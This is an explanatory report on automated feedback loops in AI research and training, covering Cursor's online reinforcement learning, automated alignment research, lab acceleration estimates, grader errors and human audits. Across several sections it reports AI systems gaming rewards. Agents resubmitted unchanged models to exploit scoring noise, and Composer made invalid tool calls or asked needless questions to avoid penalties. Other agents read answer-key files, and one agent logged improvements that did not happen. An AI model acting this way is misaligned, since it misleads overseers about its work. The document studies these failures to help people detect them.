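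Kahn notes that the agent was tuning a different and much less sophisticated model, not itself. It could learn from earlier experiments, but its underlying model was no more capable at the end than at the start. The gains therefore came very quickly but did not compound. Some critics compared autoresearch to AutoML, a family of automated tuning methods that Google and others have used for years. Those methods mostly rely on random variation or evolutionary search, whereas autoresearch uses a language model that can read papers and write arbitrary code.

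Autoresearch can run fast because grading an experiment takes only a graphics processor and a few minutes. According to VentureBeat, Eric Siu, who founded an advertising agency, wants to apply the same loop to marketing and expects teams to go from about 30 experiments a year to more than 36,500. But a customer has to reply before anyone can score an email. If a company sends 300,000 emails a year, it can use 10,000 for each of 30 experiments but only about eight for each of 36,500, far too few to show which subject line works better.

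### Cursor's loops

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has enough users to get around this problem. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how the company trains the model on whether users accept its suggestions.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts:

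expected reward = 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by making no suggestion whenever *p* is below 25%. The actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for follow-up suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Besides allowing more cycles, speed helps because the training method needs *on-policy* data, meaning suggestions from the version of the model it is about to update. Once the weights change, the old suggestions no longer show how users respond to the current model. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

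The company reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions rises by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the benefit is that programmers see fewer unwanted suggestions.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a longer cycle of about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that each cycle collects billions of tokens (pieces of text or code) from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. Before release, the new version has to pass a set of tests for regressions. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time, and reports these changes for Composer 1.5:

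| Measure | Change |
|---|---:|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

These figures also come from the company, which doesn't give margins of error or the number of cycles, so the gain per cycle is unknown. The first two measures are close to the user reactions that Composer is rewarded for. An independent check of code quality would be stronger evidence, especially since Composer had found ways to get reward without doing better work.

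The cycle can't be shorter than the time users take to react. Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and users to return only every few hours or less often. That feedback will be rarer but more informative, because users will be judging finished work. The retailer has to wait longer if it wants to score an answer by whether the shop accepted the return.

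### Automated alignment researchers

Some loops improve the training methods instead of the answers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, in small open models.

Five agents work on one behaviour in parallel. Each reads a shared survey of earlier research, proposes a method and writes it up before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approves the code, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submits it for scoring. The agents can read one another's results and extend one another's code. A run lasts up to 48 hours.

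Three to five benchmarks measure each behaviour. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. The evaluator also rejects a method if the trained model does significantly worse at school maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

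The agents never see the test questions and aren't told that a further, held-out benchmark exists. Models trained with the top-scoring method did better on that benchmark than the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The researchers then used the held-out results to choose among the leading methods, so they needed another test for the chosen method. They ran simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the trained models did better than the originals for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalise.

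For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass that proposal. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

The contest was uneven, because the human researchers submitted one version each and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the highest of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Some agents deliberately exploited the noise, and 26 of the 39 methods excluded for cheating were attempts to resubmit an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The experiment shows that a fast loop can find methods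 that work on new tests, but not that the agents have better ideas than people given the same number of tries.

Another experiment came closer to a model improving its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best reached 65% on the simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agents optimised for this measure, so the 65% probably overstates the result somewhat. The experiment also stopped after one generation, so it didn't test whether the improved model would do better at the next round of research.

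Cycle time may determine which problems such agents solve. When an experiment takes 30 minutes, they can try hundreds of ideas, but some failures appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on those failures than on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Where a laboratory's time goes

In an AI laboratory, the loop is the whole research process, and people still carry out several of its steps. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing that code has become the bottleneck. Anthropic points out that this is an example of Amdahl's law.

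A later Anthropic study found that the company's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Infinitely fast agents would make a session only 1.25 times as fast if people took as long as before, while removing the waits would make it five times as fast. The effect on a whole project is harder to calculate, because one engineer can supervise many agents and keep working while some of them wait.

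Output figures also overstate the speed of research. Engineers at Anthropic commit about five times as much code as they did six months earlier, but NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes the study's caution that more code isn't necessarily better.

### Is AI research speeding up?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

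Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least performs large portions of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5. The company based the index on internal records, including Slack messages.

The index measures who does the work, which is weak evidence of how fast the research goes. A laboratory could give a quarter of its tasks to a model and still wait just as long for computing time or a human decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that greater AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate recursive improvement, which requires gains from one cycle to increase the capacity for the next.

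Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The newest estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to unreleased results, computing data and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for wider uncertainty, METR estimates the acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times.

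METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI in research and development, and does not think growth in computing power explains it. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7, which is consistent with the company's statement in August. In informal polls, some employees estimated their own speed-up to be as high as twelvefold, so impressions of individual speed are a poor measure of the whole laboratory's pace.

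The 1.9 figure may exaggerate the improvement because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look fast. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so readers have to take more on trust than usual.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

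AI can speed up AI research without starting an acceleration that continues by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what separates the two. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three responses:

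strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms

Each response is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. If the product of these elasticities is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when staff and computing power stay fixed. At exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and below 1 it gradually slows toward a stop.

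Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate the last response at about 6.5 on that scale. For the product to exceed 1, the middle response must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra index point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

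There is almost no direct evidence for that figure, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that their productivity had increased fourfold, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold.

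At 9% per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. In this model, a gain from outside the loop, such as new staff, leads to a further 0.56 of that gain, then another 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. A laboratory could in time progress more than twice as fast as it would without the feedback, yet still slow down if its staff and computing power stopped growing.

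The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the response is rising. They cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that a model able to design its own successor without help doesn't yet exist and isn't inevitable.

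Several things could weaken the loop even if it briefly passed the threshold. Agents need computing power to test their ideas, however many they have. Ideas may become harder to find, as they have in other industries. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI keeps making only one of them cheaper, the total cost can never fall by more than half. An instant judge can't speed up the retailer's loop more than sixfold for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a period of rapid progress that ends when the part AI hasn't improved makes up most of the cost.

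They expect such spurts more in work whose results are easy to verify, such as making a model run faster, than in designing new architectures. An acceleration could therefore be confined to software, mathematics and similar fields. METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic is in a spurt or at the start of a longer acceleration, because it compares one period with another, and both patterns would produce a figure of 1.9.

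## How a loop entrenches its grader's errors

A faster loop repeats its grader's mistakes more often, which can build them into the system. This can happen in three ways. An optimiser can follow an error that was there from the start, such as a wrong label. It can also try so many changes that one of them exploits an error nobody knew about. Or developers can rebuild the grader from the loop's outputs, so that an old mistake becomes the standard for judging new answers.

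### Following a wrong label

One of the loops in Wahi's field report improved an agent that checks contracts against company policy. Human reviewers had already decided whether each clause broke the policy, and a program converted their decisions into reference labels by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation.

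One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to remove the supposed fault, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

A few wrong labels can do disproportionate damage because the optimiser responds to them by changing a general rule. Suppose five of the retailer's 100 test questions concern a restocking fee, and three of the five have reversed labels. With the restocking fee rule in place, the assistant answers all five correctly but gets credit for only two. If an edit deletes the rule, the assistant answers all five wrongly and gets credit for three. The measured pass rate rises by one percentage point, while true accuracy falls by five.

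### Finding an error nobody knew about

Wahi ran a second loop to improve an LLM judge that rated code from 1 to 5. An optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions, and the loop kept the version whose ratings came closest to a set of reference ratings. At first, the judge was off by 0.96 points on average. Then the optimiser proposed an edit that replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder.

With no rubric to apply, the judge wrote prose without ratings. The program that read its responses found no numbers, so it silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell to 0.92, and the loop adopted the empty prompt.

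A judge that gives every program the same score can have a lower average error than one that tries to rate them, because reference ratings tend to cluster in the middle. Suppose experts give four programs 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that gives them 4, 4, 2 and 4 is off by one point on average. A judge that always answers 3 can't tell good code from bad, but it is off by only half a point.

The default rating affected the result only when the optimiser tried an edit that made the judge's responses unreadable, so checking the original judge would not have revealed the problem. Wahi's account of how the error was found is inconsistent. According to the text, only a human audit caught it, but the incident is listed in a table among the automatic rejections.

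In a third case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and heavily weighted certain standard terms. No one had told the optimiser about this preference, but it changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects. The test sets of this kind had fewer than 20 cases each, and no single set size below 20 can produce both percentages, so the two measurements probably covered different cases.

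All three incidents come from one author's account of internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. The test sets ranged from 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run, though repeating a run usually changed the result by no more than one case. All the models belonged to one family. Wahi recorded failures that turned up during other work, so the report shows that such failures happen but not how often.

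### Shortcuts in a production system

Cursor has reported similar behaviour in its coding agent, Composer. According to Jackson and colleagues, the company originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing.

An example with invented numbers shows why the training favoured this. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model does better by making an invalid call, which gets the example discarded. Cursor removed the incentive by counting such calls as failures.

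Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without a fix, it would have edited code far less often. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in production but also harder to get away with, because a shortcut is less likely to satisfy real users than to pass a benchmark. The second claim holds only for shortcuts that users notice. A single clarifying question looks reasonable, and a habit of asking questions instead of making edits is much easier to see in the overall editing rate than in any one conversation.

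The shortcuts can also change as the model improves. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes increasingly sophisticated workarounds in simulated coding tasks. In one task, the model had to rebuild a removed feature, and it recovered part of the missing information from a leftover file. A task that was safe for training a weaker model may therefore have a loophole that a stronger one can find.

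### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes when developers optimise against an imperfect grader. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as graders, then optimised a language model against one of these graders and checked the results with the large model.

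The grader's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. They describe the curve in terms of how far the optimised model has moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gain in true quality is:

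best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* drafts and the grader picks one. The constant α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly the grader's errors reduce it. Under the best-of-*n* formula, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β).

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, where *n* is the number of drafts. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

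| Drafts | Distance *d* | Gain in true quality |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 2.57 | 0.92 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, choosing from 60,000 drafts gives hardly better answers than choosing from four. The average winning score rises with each row of the table because the best of a larger set is likely to score higher. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from data on up to 1,000 drafts, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000.

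Random grading error alone doesn't easily explain the fall in quality. If the grader's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. If quality and noise had equal spreads, each extra point of score would add half a point of expected quality. Expected quality would rise by less than the score, as with the winner's curse, but it would never decline. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must violate these assumptions or that some other kind of error is involved.

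Larger graders and more training data led to higher true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, graders of every size did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early and did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from that model, although that finding may depend on the training settings.

A language model with 6 billion parameters also peaked at nearly the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This seems to conflict with Cursor's experience that a more capable model finds better shortcuts, but Gao's models could only write text for a reward model to score, whereas Composer can explore the files around it.

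### What later work adds to the curve

*Direct alignment* methods train a model on preference pairs without first building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao's reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a substitute for true quality. Overoptimization can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

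Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, the best attainable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log *M*, *K*)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation can't raise the attainable gain and may exploit the grader's errors. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about a quarter, and the KL divergence the developer could allow by only about 60%.

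Aouad and colleagues tested how peak quality depends on the number of labels. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as true quality and trained graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest grader, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the data don't firmly establish the square root.

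The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a new model on the grader's scores, and no people judged the results. An LLM judge that works from written instructions has no obvious *M*, so the retailer can't use the formula to work out how far it can safely optimise against that judge.

### Rebuilding the grader from the loop's outputs

In the previous examples, the grader stayed the same while the system adapted to it. The error can become harder to detect if the grader changes too. Suppose the retailer saves each passed answer as the reference answer for similar questions, and one saved answer omits the restocking fee. In the next cycle, the judge fails a correct answer that mentions the fee, because it doesn't match the reference, and the optimiser removes the mention of the fee from the instructions. New answers then match the reference set, so checking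 them against it won't reveal the error.

In their overview of self-improving language models, Yang and colleagues define self-improvement partly as using outputs from earlier rounds as the training signal for later ones. This reuse allows both good results and mistakes to accumulate.

In self-rewarding training, the same model writes the answers and ranks them. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, studied how errors build up in one version of the method:

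1. The model writes five answers to each question.
2. It scores each answer by how much more probable it now finds that answer than the original model did.
3. The highest and lowest scorers become a preference pair, and the model trains to favour the first over the second.
4. The updated model writes and ranks the next round of answers.

The method always picks a winner, even if all five answers are equally good, and training treats that choice as certain. Training also raises the winning answer's probability, which the model uses as its score. An almost arbitrary choice can therefore become a firm preference in the next round.

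Wang and colleagues tested this on two models with about seven billion parameters each. The figures are average accuracy on five sets of science, everyday-reasoning and school maths questions. The external grader was a reward model with access to the correct answers.

| Model and grader | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2, grading itself | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
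| Llama-2, external grader | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, grading itself | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, external grader | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

The weaker model lost nine points over two rounds of grading itself, while the stronger one barely changed. Successive versions of Llama-3 ranked 39% of answer pairs in the same order after the first round and 46% after the second, whereas random rankings would match on 50%. Many of the labels that the training treated as certain were therefore close to arbitrary.

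*CREAM* gives preference labels less weight when successive versions of the model disagree. With that change, Llama-2 finished at 50.5% and Llama-3 at 83.4%. These are small models by current standards, and a stronger judge would presumably make fewer arbitrary choices.

### Confident mistakes

Majority voting, in which the model's most common answer counts as correct, has a similar weakness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows mathematically that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not the answer is right. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, training will drive its accuracy on that question towards zero.

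*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why such mistakes are hard to correct. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question. Seven give the same wrong answer, two are right and one is wrong in a different way. Majority voting rewards the seven and gives nothing to the two, so nine of the ten rewards are incorrect. If only four attempts had shared the wrong answer and two were still right, six rewards would have been incorrect. When the most common answer is right, every reward is correct. The grading is therefore worst when the model is most confident in a mistake.

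To separate the causes, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems and introduced errors into otherwise correct rewards. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than withholding rewards from right ones, because an undeserved reward pushes the model towards a wrong answer, while a missing one weakens the push towards the right answer. When the model graded itself by majority vote, the errors grew during training and shifted towards undeserved rewards. With an LLM judge, rewards depended less on the model's confidence overall but could still depend strongly on it for wrong answers.

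Tan and colleagues address this by training several different models together and using their combined answers to set the rewards. A mistake that one model makes confidently often shows up as a disagreement within the group, though this method can't expose a mistake that all the models share. It did 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method they tested and came within 3.6% of training with the true answers.

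### Skills rewritten thirty times

*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* examines the extreme case, in which a model rewrites its own guidance and nothing checks the result. Each of six models received an expert-written skill, a one-sentence description of the skill's topic, and instructions to find problems and improve the text. Each model then kept rewriting its own latest version, for 30 rounds in total. Agents running on the same model used the rewritten skills.

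On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks with automatic checks, the average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after the first rewrite and 14.6 points lower after the thirtieth, with every agent ending up worse off. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7% with the original skill to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that the models achieved with no skill.

To see what had disappeared, the researchers asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They also divided the original skills into individual steps, rules and facts. After 30 rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own versions had survived, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. In the rewritten SkillsBench skills, restoring the missing items that appeared in none of the model's versions recovered most of the lost performance, about twice as much as restoring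 the other missing items.

The rewrites therefore tended to remove what the model would not have written itself, which was often what made the skill valuable. In the retailer's case, the usual 30-day returns window would probably survive repeated rewriting, but a 14-day exception for printers might not. The study had no grader, so it doesn't show how much one would help. A grader that shared the model's assumptions might well approve the same deletions.

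### Stagnation recorded as progress

A loop's own records can look good while the system gets worse. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an AI agent edit a website's signup pages to increase signups. A program simulated the users, whose decisions depended on features such as page size and the number of signup steps. The agent had no access to the simulation.

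Each run lasted six cycles. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding which changes to keep and ran each of them three times:

| Who or what decided | Kept changes that brought no gain or a loss | Highest number of signups | Final number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

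The website started with an average of 33.3 signups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes left signups flat or lowered them. When the agent graded itself, it kept every change and finished 19% below its best version. The zero in the last row is there because the rule kept a change only if signups rose.

In one run, the first three changes raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a testimonial and other standard marketing features, and signups fell to 91, but the log recorded six improvements in a row. The early changes had fixed obvious faults, so changes that sounded sensible also raised signups. Once those faults were gone, the agent's idea of a good page no longer reliably predicted which changes would help.

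The stronger judge had access to every file, the exact changes and its earlier verdicts, and it was instructed to reject changes that lacked good evidence. It still accepted 40% of the changes that brought no gain and rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. It could detect that a page had become larger but could not estimate how much that would put users off.

The same judge made no such mistakes on a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements that it could check in the files. Its mistakes on the first task came from a lack of information about users. A variant of the measured rule told the agent only whether the loop had kept its change, without the signup figures. This variant finished with almost as many signups, 110.0, so most of the benefit appears to come from making the right decision about each change.

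This was a small pilot with one agent model and simulated users. Measured signups were also an imperfect goal. They rose when the agent removed the email verification step, but a real company might have gained mainly unverified accounts.

### Warning signs inside the loop

A developer can watch for several signs of an entrenched error without stopping the loop. Each sign also has a harmless explanation, so it warrants a closer look but does not prove a fault.

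| Sign | What to record in each cycle | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's score rises but the held-out score doesn't | Both scores | Chance, if the held-out set is small |
| Answers get longer or repeat stock phrases | Typical length, common openings and phrases | Customers are asking harder questions |
| Answers become less varied | The number of different answers to the same question | The model has settled on the right answer |
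| The score reaches 100% | The score on each test set | The test has become too easy |
| Graders disagree more often | Agreement between two graders on the same answers | The new answers are harder to judge |

On Wahi's largest test set, one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The two gains were close, as a developer would hope. Most of Wahi's other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so one case could move the score by 12 to 25 points. Even with a large set, a developer can detect the grader's bias from a gap between training and held-out gains only if the held-out labels come from a better source than the grader.

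Response length is useful to track because it is easy to measure and easy for a model to exploit, but correcting for it doesn't solve the underlying problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length penalty did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. A developer who removes one shortcut should therefore expect the model to learn another, and also track other simple behaviours, such as how often the assistant asks a question or declines to answer.

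A perfect score can mean that the system has found the answer key. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents could open files from previous evaluations that contained the expected results, and they passed all 47 cases in one test set. With the files and tools removed, the same agent passed 68.1%. One case exposed the cheating because its expected answer was nonsensical. It treated an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, so an honest agent would have failed the case.

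The retailer could have a second judge, from a different model family, grade 200 answers in each cycle and track how often the two judges agree. If they agreed on 90% of answers at first and on 78% ten cycles later, the 12-point drop would be more than three times its standard error. Such a drop may mean that the assistant has learned to exploit a weakness that only the first judge has.

Continued agreement between the two judges is less informative, because they may share the weakness. If both misread the restocking fee rule in the same way, every record in the table could look normal, and the retailer would need someone who knows the policy to find the mistake.

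## Human audits: how many labels, which ones and how often

In a *human audit*, people label a planned sample of the system's outputs. The retailer can use the labels to estimate the true pass rate from the judge's, and to check whether the judge still makes the errors it made when the loop began.

### Correcting the pass rate

The formula for a skill's observed pass rate also applies to the assistant as a whole. If *t* is the true share of good answers, *q* the judge's false-pass rate and *f* its false-fail rate:

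raw rate = (1 − *f* − *q*)*t* + *q*

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

true rate = (raw rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. The retailer's judge has a false-pass rate of 0.30 and a false-fail rate of 0.10, so its raw 72% pass rate is corrected to (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.70, the figure the expert found.

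The two kinds of error cancel exactly when the true rate is *q*/(*q* + *f*), which is 75% for this judge. The judge overstates quality below that rate and understates it above. A true rate of 40% would show up as 54%, and 95% as 87%, so an assistant that improved by 55 points would appear to have improved by 33.

The correction divides by 1 − *f* − *q*, which enlarges sampling error along with the signal. For the strict judge in the skill-library experiment, that divisor is only 0.04, so a one-point change in its raw pass rate would move the corrected rate by 25 points.

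Correcting the results of a judge that gives grades instead of verdicts requires a table of error rates, one for each combination of true grade and awarded grade. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulates a judge that awards six grades to 1,000 papers and is biased toward the middle ones. It gave "weak accept" to about 312 papers when 250 deserved it. The correction lowered the estimate to about 265 but raised the estimate's standard error from 2.4 papers to 11.8.

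### When the judge saves labels and when it wastes them

The corrected rate is uncertain because the retailer has estimated three quantities from samples. If the judge grades *n* answers, and the audit contains *m*<sub>bad</sub> bad answers and *m*<sub>good</sub> good ones, then:

standard error = √[ raw(1 − raw)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*<sub>bad</sub> + *t*²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>good</sub> ] / (1 − *f* − *q*)

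In the original audit, 30 of the 100 answers were bad. If the judge grades 1,000 more, the standard error is 6.4 points, and a 95% interval extends about 12.5 points either side of the estimate. If it grades a million, the interval still extends 11.6 points either side, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adjusts the interval slightly for small samples and tests it in simulations with the same error rates as the retailer's judge. With 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval built from raw scores almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate where the errors canceled out.

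The retailer could also ignore the judge and average its 100 labels. That gives an interval of plus or minus 9 points, which is narrower than the corrected one. It is therefore better to use the labels to measure the assistant directly than to calibrate this judge.

With a more accurate judge, the corrected estimate can be more precise than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal, this requires both to be below about 15% when half of all answers are good, about 13% when 70% are good, and about 7% when 90% are good. The judge therefore has to improve as the assistant does, or calibrating it will no longer be worthwhile.

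None of seven recent judges met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, making 56 pairs of judge and answerer. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in six pairs. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it did so in none.

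Accuracy poorly predicted which judges reduced the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would be almost as accurate. The largest saving came from using GPT-5.5 to judge the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which cut the labels needed by about 31%.

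Choi and colleagues also accounted for the cost of running the judge. In the best pair, using the judge saved money if a human label cost more than 9 cents. In the weakest of the six useful pairs, a label had to cost more than $21.55. These figures slightly overstate the judge's value because they assume that the developer can choose how many good and bad answers to label. In practice, nobody knows which answers are bad until someone has read them.

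### Why a calibration expires

The formula still works if the assistant gets better or worse, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but in a feedback loop they often change.

Suppose a new judge's false-pass and false-fail rates both start at 0.10. Over several cycles, the false-fail rate stays at 0.10, but the false-pass rate rises to 0.40.

| | Raw pass rate | Corrected with the old rates | True rate |
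|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First audit | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Several cycles later | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The old calibration corrects the judge's pass rate of 0.74 to (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80. The current false-pass rate of 0.40 gives (0.74 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.68. The earlier corrected rate was 0.70, so the old calibration shows a 10-point gain when the true rate fell by 2 points.

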